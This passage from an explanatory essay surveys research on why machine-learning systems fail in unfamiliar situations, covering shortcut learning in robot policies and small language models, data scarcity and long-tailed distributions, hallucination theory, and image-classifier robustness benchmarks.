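Finding a shortcut inside a system doesn't prove that the system will fail. If the stable signal is perfect (γ = 1), training still gives the shortcut some weight, but Li proves that the stable signal always gets more, so the system makes no errors in any setting. The model is limited to two independent signals, and it covers shortcuts that outweigh the stable signal because they predict better. It can't explain why the network in the star example relied on position, which predicted no better than shape, because it doesn't measure how easy each signal is to learn.

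### Robots that ignore their instructions

Some of the clearest real cases come from robot policies, systems that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes used to train many policies. It combines separately collected data sets, most of which cover few scenes and hardly overlap in appearance. The look of a scene therefore reveals which data set it came from, which narrows down the task. In a simulator, the researchers told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a coke can instead, a task from another part of the collection.

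They measure the problem by how much the camera's viewpoint reveals about the task, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). For two data sets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, this measure equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the data sets, measured as entropy in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each data set, C is 0 and the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

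This assumes that tasks and viewpoints vary independently within each data set. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on new combinations dropped to zero.

They also retrained π0, a general-purpose policy, on a real robot arm using two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. On unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the wrong task. The researchers then added recordings of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success on the unfamiliar pairings rose to 75%, and they no longer saw any shortcut behaviour. The added recordings included none of the failing pairings, yet they prevented many of the failures, as one would expect if the failures had a common cause. But the experiment was small, and the researchers knew in advance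 that the viewpoint was the shortcut. They concede that they did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from the full collection.

The data are only part of the explanation. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several policies on the same recordings of two simulated tasks, again with one viewpoint per task. They also tried a remedy they call task scrubbing. A small added network learns to guess the task from the image features, while the part of the policy that produces those features learns to make it fail. The visual cue keeps changing during training, and the instruction becomes the more dependable guide to the task. The table shows results averaged over three training runs.

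| Policy | Training | Success with familiar pairings | Success with swapped viewpoints | Followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | ordinary | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | scrubbed | 74% | 73% | 0% |
| π0 | ordinary | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0 | scrubbed | 69% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | ordinary | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | scrubbed | 45% | 28% | 28% |

After ordinary training, π0 attempted the wrong task in nearly every swapped trial. SmolVLA never did, but it still completed only 10% of these trials. Its failures arose under the shift but were not shortcut failures in the researchers' sense, so shortcuts of that kind cannot explain every failure under distribution shift.

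When the researchers replaced the pretrained vision-language model inside SmolVLA with an earlier version, the policy followed the viewpoint in an average of 45% of swapped trials. The standard deviation across the three runs was 26 percentage points, a sign of underspecification. They also found that a vision-language model's general benchmark scores did not predict how prone the resulting policy was to shortcuts.

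Gerigk and colleagues then blocked individual streams of information inside the policies. In the early layers, the image pushed the planned action towards the task associated with the viewpoint. The policies differed mainly in whether later layers used the instruction to correct this. A simple classifier could still identify the task from the image features after scrubbing, so a policy can carry a shortcut internally without acting on it.

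In a test on a real robot, the colour of a cup and a towel in the background both revealed the task. Scrubbing raised one policy's success on swapped combinations from 0% to 100%, though in a single training run. Scrubbing was less reliable for π0.5 in the simulator, where one of the three runs still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time.

### Language models with planted shortcuts

A failure after a shift doesn't by itself show which rule a system learned. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted known shortcuts and checked whether the errors matched them. They trained small language models of about ten million parameters to evaluate arithmetic expressions and give the last digit of the result. One model could read all of its working so far. The other was recursive: it worked on each sub-problem in a fresh context and passed back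 only the answer.

In one of the six designs, an early step produces a digit z, and the expression then comes to z⁴ + Y. During training, Y always has the value that makes the answer equal to z. If z is 3, for example, z⁴ ends in 1, Y is 2 and the answer is 3. A model can get this right by doing the sum or by copying z from its working. In the test, Y can be anything. If z is 3 and Y is 7, the right answer is 8, but copying still gives 3.

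The model with access to all its working scored 100% on new expressions of the familiar kind and 7% once the shortcut no longer worked. It then gave z as the answer 92.7% of the time, whereas guessing digits at random would have produced z about 10% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to z at the final step, scored 87.3%. Across all six designs, the first model scored between 0.3% and 14.7% after the change, and the recursive model scored between 86% and 99.7%.

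The gap also appeared when nobody had planted a shortcut. On calculations whose working was 25–50% longer than any in training, the model with the full view scored 24.5% and the recursive model 99.3%. Shortcuts may explain this too, but the errors alone aren't enough to identify one.

The recursive model did well because its designers knew which parts of the working were irrelevant and hid them. This protects only against shortcuts that depend on the hidden information. Yang and colleagues left out some designs in which the shortcut was available from the sub-problem alone, because the recursive model could then learn it too.

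### Where this view parts from the causal-model view

Proponents of both views can agree that the failing system hasn't learned a rule that still works after the change, but they differ on why. On the causal-model view, the system lacks a certain kind of knowledge. On the shortcut view, it may be able to represent the right rule, but training doesn't favour that rule over a shortcut. Yang and colleagues prove that a model with access to all its working can carry out any rule the recursive model can, with at most a constant factor more parameters. In their experiments, however, such a model still learned the shortcuts.

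They explain this by treating training as a search for the shortest rule that fits the data. Suppose a system has to recognise strings of zeros followed by equally many ones, and trains on every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of these two can be shorter than a rule for comparing the numbers of zeros and ones, and it fits every training example, but it wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer string that qualifies. A preference for short rules is useful in familiar situations. There are few short rules, so one that fits many examples probably doesn't fit them by luck, and will mostly hold for further examples from the same mix. This argument doesn't show that the rule will hold for other mixes. The account is an idealisation, because real networks do not search for the shortest rule.

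The two views are partly compatible, since shortcuts could be why systems never acquire a causal model. But they predict different results from some repairs. If developers enlarge a system so that it can represent causal relations, the shortcut view predicts no improvement unless the right rule also becomes easier to learn or fits the training data better.

The two-signal example also gives a reason to favour causal knowledge. A system that knew how reliable the shortcut was in each setting could follow it when ρ was 0.9 or 0.7 and ignore it when ρ was −0.2. Its error rates would be 5%, 15% and 20%, at least as good as either fixed rule in every setting. A system trained only to ignore the shortcut would not achieve this.

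### Remedies, and the shortcuts nobody has listed

If training leads a system to rely on the wrong feature, developers can collect data in which that feature no longer predicts the answer, hide the feature from the system, or change the training to make the feature harder to use. D'Amour and colleagues also recommend stress tests, in which developers specify what a system must do in situations that matter and check it on inputs designed to expose violations. Repeating the ordinary test would not help, because models with the same score on it can behave differently on other inputs.

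Whether removing a shortcut must reduce accuracy in familiar situations depends on why training preferred it. When the right feature predicts the answer equally well, as a robot's instruction does, the system need not lose accuracy, but sometimes it still does. For example, π0.5's success with familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%. When the shortcut carries extra information, a loss is unavoidable. In the two-signal example, switching to the stable signal raises the error rate from 5% to 20% in training and from 15% to 20% in the milder of the two new settings. The switch is worthwhile only if the developers expect something like the harsher setting.

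Somebody usually has to identify a shortcut before it can be removed, and no designer can list them all in advance. Geirhos and colleagues point out that some shortcuts are image patterns almost invisible to people, and that large, varied data sets still contain many shortcuts. Removing a known one may not be enough. Amazon developed a hiring tool that favoured men, and removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the tool could infer their gender from the names of women's colleges. Geirhos and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to overcome shortcut learning entirely.

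Some remedies do not require a full list. Task scrubbing, for example, requires only a label for each task, not the name of the misleading cue. However, Gerigk and colleagues set its strength for each policy partly by measuring success on the swapped combinations, so they still needed examples of the failure. They describe tuning it on familiar situations alone as an open problem.

Another possibility is to train in several settings and look for features whose relation to the answer changes between them. Ordinary training averages over the settings, so it misses these changes. In Li's model, two equally common settings with ρ at 1 and 0.8 lead to the same choice as a constant ρ of 0.9. Comparing the settings could reveal the change, but it would not reveal a shortcut that was equally reliable in all of them.

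Developers can also train several models that differ only in their random seeds and treat disagreement between them as a warning. D'Amour and colleagues note that such groups of models are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Nobody has to identify a shortcut beforehand. But this works only when different runs learn different rules. If the shortcut predicts better than the right feature in training, all the models will probably learn it and give the same wrong answer.

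## The view that rare cases are a shortage of data

The simplest explanation is that learning systems do badly on whatever they have seen little of, and that these failures have no deeper cause. On this view, a bus in snow and a move to a snowy city cause trouble for the same reason, and more or better-chosen data would fix both. Experiments on image recognition support much of this. However, the mathematics of rare events shows that recording whatever happens is a very slow way to get the missing data. This fix therefore depends on whether developers can seek out or make the rare examples.

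### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, an image model OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, lost much less accuracy under distribution shift than earlier models, an improvement that years of work on new algorithms had not produced. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, a standard image test, CLIP's accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points, compared with about 12 for earlier models.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the mix of images, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the loss function. They measured *effective robustness*, a model's accuracy after a shift minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model that did equally well before the shift. Earlier studies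 had ruled out the number of images by finding that training on a random part of a data set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues then trained models on 463,622 ImageNet pictures and found that those that learned from captions were no more robust than those that learned from plain labels. When trained on a more varied web collection, a model that made almost no use of language was about as robust as CLIP. They concluded that the mix of images was the main cause.

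It was still unclear how the mix helps. Varied pictures might teach a model to recognise objects in any style, or the web collection might simply contain the styles that the tests treat as unfamiliar. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles came from having seen them in training. The researchers removed drawings, paintings and other renditions from a web collection and trained a CLIP model on the remaining 57 million natural images. It scored 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on a random sample of the same size. When they replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, the score rose to 40.8%, and accuracy on natural images hardly changed.

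Training on other styles of image can still help a model with a style it hasn't seen. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of small CLIP models on sketches. A model trained almost entirely on natural images scored 19.5%. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised the score to 30.1%. Adding sketches of the tested objects as well raised it to 44.3%, so less than half of the total gain came without sketches. Adding sketches of only some of the other possible answers instead lowered the score from 30.1% to 28.1%, perhaps because the model learned that any sketch must show one of those objects. Adding sketches of things that were not possible answers raised it to 36.9%.

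So the right data did fix the failure, as the view predicts. But most of the improvement required examples of the failing kind, and no collection so far seems varied enough to make these unnecessary. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) compared six models trained on different collections, each of which produced a list of possible labels for every image. For sketches, the lists included the right label about 85% of the time on average, but for the worst class they never did, whichever collection the model was trained on. Improving accuracy on a rare class can also take many more examples. According to *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), each equal gain in accuracy on a concept requires multiplying the number of training examples of it.

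### How much of the world is still unseen

Developers can use the *Good-Turing method* to estimate how much their data have missed. Alan Turing devised it, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a fleet of cars has logged a million events, and 20,000 of them are each the only one of their type. The estimated probability that the next event will be of a new type is 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 2%.

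In the whole log, 2% of events are of a type that appears only once. If the log is shuffled, the last event therefore has a 2% chance of being of a type not found among the other 999,999. The next event on the road is in almost the same position, which is why its chance of being a new type is also about 2%. This argument assumes that events are independent and come from an unchanging mix. The estimate also depends on what someone decides to count as a type, and it will be higher if an overturned trailer at night is a different type from one by day.

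How quickly the 2% falls with more data depends on the tail. Suppose the probability pᵢ of the i-th most common type is proportional to i^(−b), where b is greater than 1. A smaller b means a heavier tail. A type is missing from n independent events with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected unseen share is

U(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The factor (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ is close to 0 for types much more common than one in n, and close to 1 for types much rarer than that. The unseen share is therefore roughly the total probability of all types rarer than one in n. These begin at a rank k where k^(−b) is proportional to 1/n, so k grows as n^(1/b). The total probability beyond rank k shrinks as k^(−(b − 1)), as one can check by integrating x^(−b) from k to infinity. Substituting n^(1/b) for k gives

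U(n) ∝ n^(−(b − 1)/b).

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the same law and confirms it in simulations. At b = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2, so halving the unseen share takes 32 (2⁵) times as much data. The fleet in the example would need 32 million events to reduce its unseen share from 2% to 1%, and 3.2 trillion to reduce it to 0.1%.

Hutter's learner is a table that recalls the answers it has seen and fails on everything else, and he calls it unrealistic as a model of deep learning. But the law does not depend entirely on the table. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers a system that learns the rules behind layered, grammar-like data, and finds that the number of rules learned also grows as n^(1/b).

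### Whether ambiguity makes learning slower still

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that the problem is much worse than a shortage of data. A driver can often respond to a situation in several safe ways, but a recording shows only one. They argue that this ambiguity adds noise to training, which drowns out what the system could learn from rare scenes. Both lead Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

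Their network learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts its settings slightly after each example. Over T steps, a rare scene with probability p pushes the relevant setting in the right direction about pT times. Common scenes, where the recorded answer varies at random, push the same setting back and forth. These pushes partly cancel, leaving a total of about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The useful signal exceeds this noise only when pT > √(T/d), so T must exceed 1/(dp²). Meeting the scene once takes about 1/p steps. Because the number of steps needed to learn the scene depends on 1/p² instead of 1/p, the exponent of the learning curve halves to (b − 1)/(2b).

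| b | Data needed to halve the unseen share (Hutter) | Data needed to halve the error (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 1,024 times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) support this claim with an order-of-magnitude argument about one artificial network, though they write in their companion post, *Driving The Long Tail*, that they have proved it rigorously. In their construction, the common type of scene makes up 90% of the data and has two valid answers, while every rare scene has only one. The bound matters only for scenes rarer than 1/d. With d = 1,000, the bound for a scene with a probability of 1 in 100 is 10 steps, but the system needs about 100 steps just to encounter such a scene. For a one-in-a-million scene, the bound is a billion steps, compared with about a million to encounter it.

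The argument also assumes, without showing it, that common scenes keep adding noise to the settings for rare ones throughout training. But in the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct, the units that handle rare scenes are off during common scenes, and units of this kind receive no adjustment while they are off. The noise should therefore fade as the network approaches that solution. They would need to show that it lasts long enough to cause the slowdown.

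Independent work does not confirm the halved exponent. Hutter extended his model to cases where the recorded answer varies at random, and found the original exponent plus an extra error that usually shrinks faster. But his learner keeps a separate record for each type, so noise about one type can't interfere with another. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a simple model that predicts the next word, where many continuations are valid and all the settings start at zero. With b greater than 1, the steps needed to reach a relative error ε grow as (1/ε)^(b/(b − 1)), which again means 32 times as many steps to halve the error at b = 1.25. Their method uses all the data at every step, so it lacks the random noise that Mobileye's argument depends on. They also found a different law for sign descent, a stand-in for the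 training method that most language models use, so the rate depends partly on the algorithm.

The factor of 32 follows from the frequencies alone for any system that needs an example of a type before it can handle that type, while the factor of 1,024 is a hypothesis about one way of training. Either factor is discouraging for a company that plans only to keep recording more data.

### Why a good learner memorises rare examples

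Feldman (2019) proves in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data have a long tail, memorising single examples can be necessary for the best achievable accuracy, even though it may seem like a failure to learn anything general.

Feldman treats each category as a mixture of subgroups, such as birds of different species seen from different angles. In a training set of n examples, some subgroups will appear just once. Such an example may come from a subgroup that makes up about one in n of all cases, in which case memorising its label will help with later ones, or it may be an outlier that will almost never recur. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two, so the learner has to memorise both kinds to benefit from the useful ones.

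Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 types, with the i-th most common type having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. A learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, whose error rate is about 15% when there are ten equally common answers. Feldman also points to experiments with privacy-preserving training, which limits how much a model can depend on any single example. In one experiment, accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 82.7%, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training.

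This supports the data view, because a system can memorise odd cases and still be making the best use of its data. But the proof assumes the learner cannot work out the rare answers from the rest of the data. A system with a causal model might be able to work out the answer for a bus in snow by combining what it has learned about buses and about snow.

Systems trained on data can handle new combinations of familiar features to some extent. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), models did better on unseen combinations, such as a new pairing of shape and colour, when training included more different values of each feature. This held even when the number of combinations shown for each value stayed the same. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising a rare feature can help a system handle that feature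 in new combinations. If so, developers need examples of the parts of rare scenes but not of every whole scene, which leaves much less to collect.

Vision-language models join a part trained on images to a part trained on text. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found that such a model can fail to recognise a concept that both parts have learned if the concept was missing from the paired images and text used to join them. They attribute this to differences in how the two parts organise concepts. For example, text models usually represent the relation between Paris and France much like that between London and the UK, while vision models do so far less often. Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist however large the models become, because it reflects differences between pictures and language.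 A developer can still add the missing pairs, but the system already had enough examples of the concept itself.

### Language models and facts seen once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) calculate a link between rarity and error for base models, which are language models trained only to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to give a false answer for at least 20% of birthdays.

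The reason is again the Good-Turing estimate. If 20% of the birthday statements concern someone whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of new ones will concern someone whose birthday never appeared. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, will name a date for these people about as often as the text would. It can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it is nearly always wrong. The model may know the birthdays that appeared once, but they matter here because their number can be used to estimate how many are missing.

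The theorem behind this states that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears just once, N is the number of examples and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 20% and a billion examples, the bound is 18.9% minus δ. With a million examples it is only about 8% minus δ, so the theorem has real force only for very large data sets.

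In the simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the rate of false statements rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts that appeared once in the training data, which is consistent with the theory. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, without adding new facts, halved that rate in some cases but worsened calibration.

The result applies to arbitrary facts, which no pattern could reveal. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the analysis, found no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic, or on facts that appear several times. Kalai and colleagues list other causes of error, including distribution shift and models that fit the task badly. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. A related model that spelled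 the word out first got the right answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference more to the weaker model than to any lack of data. They point out that even errors about arbitrary facts are avoidable, because a model can answer that it doesn't know. They argue that the usual tests encourage models to guess by giving no credit for that answer.

Systems also sometimes succeed on what they have not seen. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once in data sets from materials science and genomics. Models trained on data with a larger share of these facts made more correct discoveries, which by definition were not in the data. In these fields, known facts make some unseen statements more plausible than others. If half of the plausible ones are true, their theory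 predicts one discovery for every false statement of this kind.

Novelty can therefore raise the error rate by at most the share of cases that are unseen, and it does so by that much only if nothing the system has learned carries over to them. Driving probably falls between birthdays, where knowing other people's doesn't help with a stranger's, and arithmetic, where learned rules apply to new problems. A car that has learned to avoid solid objects can apply some of that learning to an overturned trailer.

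### How sampling can mislead

These estimates measure how often new types of event occur, but not how much harm those events do. In the Nautilus excerpt, Levesque uses an imaginary collection of a trillion numbers to show why this matters. Nearly all the numbers are small, but 1,000 of them are around 100 trillion. Someone who doesn't know this tries to estimate the average by sampling.

| Numbers sampled | Average so far |
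|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | about 10,000 |
| 1 billion | about 10,000 |
| The whole collection | 100,000 |

The average can look stable after a billion samples and still be only a tenth of the true value. Each draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding one of the huge numbers, so a billion draws will miss all of them about 37% of the time.

Levesque then supposes that each number is the yearly death toll from a new technology, meant to solve a problem that kills 36,000 people a year. The sample average of 10,000 deaths makes the technology look like a great improvement, but it would actually kill almost three times as many people as the problem does. The Good-Turing estimate could correctly show that unseen outcomes are extremely rare, but it contains no information about how bad they are.

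The example is deliberately extreme. Averages for driving should settle much sooner, because there is a limit to how many people a single car crash can kill. But Levesque's point about method also holds for less extreme distributions. A team that starts with the most common cases and works toward rarer ones can cover 99.9% of cases without having handled any of those that do the most harm.

### Choosing the data

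The slow learning curves and Levesque's misleading averages both depend on examples arriving at their natural frequency, but developers can collect examples in other ways. Suppose a scene occurs once in ten million, and a system needs 1,000 examples of it. Waiting for them would take about ten billion scenes. A team that knows which scene it needs can instead search old recordings, stage the scene or simulate it, and the effort then depends on the search or the simulator rather than on the scene's rarity. In the experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, replacing some of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions without increasing the total number of images.

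In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe an automated version of this. Mobileye's tool, Meteor, examines a driving model's mistakes and proposes a type of scene that might explain them, such as pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes and generates artificial ones if it finds too few. If the model does much worse on these scenes than on average, Meteor treats the weakness as real and adds them to the training data.

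The aim is to reduce the average loss on the worst type of scene, rather than the average over all scenes, which a motorcyclist lying in the road barely affects. Averaging within each type also keeps the system from fitting itself to a single mislabelled picture. This is a sensible answer to slow learning, but the source is a vendor's post about its own product, and the post reports no measurements of how many failures the method removes.

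Simulation alone does not answer Levesque's objection. In his story, the simulated death tolls mislead because the simulator produces disasters only at their natural rate. Developers have to steer it towards rare events, which requires some idea of what those events are. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", but Meteor starts from mistakes on recorded scenes. It may find many variations of a known weakness and still miss a type of scene that nobody has recorded or imagined.

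Choosing data well can also require knowing why a system fails. More of the same recordings would not help after the ban on right turns, or where training favours a shortcut. New data can correct the first failure only if the developers know that the law has changed, and the second only if they have examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

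## The view that the failures have several separate causes

Other researchers doubt that the failures come from a single defect. In their view, "unforeseen situation", like "accident at night", only describes when a failure happened, so failures under the same label can need quite different repairs. Experiments on image classifiers support this view, because methods that helped with one kind of shift often did nothing for another. The main evidence against it is that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually do better after a shift too, but that pattern can arise without a common cause.

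### Five failures at one junction

Suppose five driverless cars fail at the same junction. Low sun blinds the first car's camera, and the car fails to detect a cyclist. The second turns right because its software predates the city's ban on right turns. The third blocks a fire engine because its software ranks the rule against crossing a solid line above the duty to make way. The fourth has time to compare only fifty possible paths and doesn't find the one that would have avoided a swerving van. The fifth stops on the wrong side of the station because its passenger asked for "the entrance" and there are two.

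An engineer could log all five failures as unforeseen situations, but their causes are poor sensing, a changed fact, a wrong priority between goals, too little search and an ambiguous instruction. Lidar would help with the glare, and an update would help with the ban. Someone would have to decide when a car may cross a solid line, the path planner would need a faster computer, and the last car should have asked which entrance its passenger meant. None of these repairs would prevent any of the other four failures. Even a single recall can have more than one cause. In June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, named two for one recall.

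The example also counts against each single-cause explanation. A perfect causal model would not settle whether making way matters more than obeying the solid line. Removing shortcuts would not give the planner more time, and more recordings would not show which entrance the last car's passenger meant.

Someone who believes in a common cause can answer that a car that understood its surroundings well enough would have slowed down in the glare, read the new road sign and asked about the entrance. That is plausible for those three cars but less so for the one that blocked the fire engine, which may have predicted every consequence correctly and still ranked the wrong one highest.

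However, the list records where each decision went wrong but not how the car reached it, and one training method may have produced several of the faults. Any two failures also look separate when described in enough detail. The view therefore needs evidence that fixing one failure does not fix others, or that systems that handle one kind of situation well are no better at others.

### What current models get wrong

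*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, sorts 8,573 failed answers into eleven causes, none of which accounted for more than 21% of the failures. Causes that involved misperceiving something visible together accounted for 53%, failing to infer something the picture did not show directly for 41%, and faulty logic for only 5%. But when at least five models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Different models can therefore fail a given task for the same reason even though failures across the whole test have several causes.

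Models agree less on questions that people find easy. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 questions about images that were each answered correctly by at least 85% of the reference participants. All eleven strong models answered 261 of these correctly. At least one model failed on each of the others, about half the total, but nine or more models failed on only two. If all the models had the same serious defect, nearly all of them would be expected to fail on many of the same questions. Shared failures were more common in *HumanSightBench* (2026), where all eight models compared before GPT-6 Astra was added had failed on 16% of the 2,876 items in all three runs. The remaining weaknesses ranged from reading text to tracking movement and judging space, so even these shared failures need not have one cause.

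### Repairs that helped with some shifts and not others

A more direct test is to repair one kind of failure and see whether others disappear. Researchers did this on a large scale with the image classifiers of 2020. Many groups had trained classifiers to withstand artificial corruption, such as added noise, blur or simulated fog, and hoped this would also help with natural changes in the pictures.

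In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic image changes mostly did not carry over to natural distribution shifts. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they introduced effective robustness, which Fang and colleagues later applied to CLIP.

Among models with special training or extra data, accuracy on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on a newly collected version of ImageNet. That accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. Resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to cause a mistake, had a correlation of −0.05 with the same measure.

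Adversarial training, in which a system learns from such altered images, did help with one natural problem, which is that classifiers often change their answer between neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. On one set of videos, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 percentage points more accurate on the worst frames than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But the training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that, among models of one standard design, the adversarially trained ones were still 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the others. Larger and more varied training sets were the only change that helped with several natural shifts, and they helped only a little. In the best case on the new version of ImageNet, they reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

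Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed part of this. They compared the effects of larger models, more training data, a different architecture and several ways of distorting the training images. They used new tests, which included artistic renditions of objects and photographs of shopfronts. The shopfront models learned from North American pictures and then had to classify shops in France by type of business. The table gives the error rates of one standard network with different distortions.

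| Distortion of training images | Renditions | North American shopfronts | French shopfronts | Extra errors in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% | 29.5 points |
| Speckled noise | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% | 28.9 points |
| Repainting in the style of artworks | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% | 29.4 points |
| AugMix (random mixtures of simple edits) | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% | 28.8 points |
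| DeepAugment (distortion by a second network) | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% | 28.6 points |

AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced the error rate on renditions to 53.2%, more than ten points below that of the untreated network. But every version's error rate was about 29 points higher in France than in the country where the training photographs were taken. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the distortions make a network rely less on surface texture, which differs between a photograph and a painting, whereas French shops differ in architecture and design. They conclude that "no evaluated method consistently improves robustness" and that future work must study several shifts at once.

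They also found that every method that helped with artificial corruption helped with 1,000 real blurry photographs, and took this as evidence against Taori and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because artificial blur resembles real blur but has little in common with the subtle differences between two collections of ordinary photographs. Together they suggest that the failures have a handful of causes, each responsible for failures under several similar shifts.

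The French result also fits the view that failures on rare cases come from a shortage of data, since the training set contained no French shops. But if more data is the remedy, each failure needs different data, and pictures of French shops would probably not help with paintings. The figures are now dated. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that the usual tests of this kind contain shifts only relative to ImageNet, whereas newer models train on images from across the web and may have seen such pictures.

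### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that different shifts have something in common came a year later. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy after a shift. When they plotted the two accuracies on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. R², which is 1 when one accuracy perfectly predicts the other, was 0.996 for the new version of ImageNet, 0.990 for artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size or training time moved it along the same line. Miller and colleagues wrote that diverse shifts "may share common phenomena".

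There were exceptions. Among models that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. For one kind of random noise, R² was only 0.44.

Miller and colleagues also offered a simple mathematical model of the line. Each picture is a list of d numbers. Pictures of one class scatter around a point μ and pictures of the other around −μ, both with spread σ. A linear classifier weights the numbers and adds them up. Its accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where m is the component of μ along the direction of its weights and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

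The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres a distance β in a random direction. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, so this movement typically changes m by only about β/√d. If d is large enough to ignore that, the accuracy becomes

Φ((α/γ) × (m/σ)).

Applying the inverse of Φ to both accuracies gives the stretched scale. On that scale, the shift multiplies every classifier's value by the same factor, α/γ, which produces the straight line. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 81.5%, and one with 99% falls to 94.8%.

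The classifiers in this model need not share any defect. The shift makes the task harder for all of them, including the one that is best on familiar data. Its direction is random and unrelated to what any of them learned. A linear relationship between accuracy before and after a shift can also appear when the defects are separate. Suppose a classifier has ten unrelated weaknesses, and doubling its size reduces all of them. Accuracy before and after a shift would rise together, but repairing one weakness would leave the other nine.

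The line does show that, for many shifts, improving a model on its ordinary task also improves it after the shift. This is a sort of shared remedy, but it is unspecific and doesn't remove the gap. In the example with α/γ at 0.7, the better classifier has an error rate of 1% before the shift and 5.2% after.

### Averages that hide opposite trends

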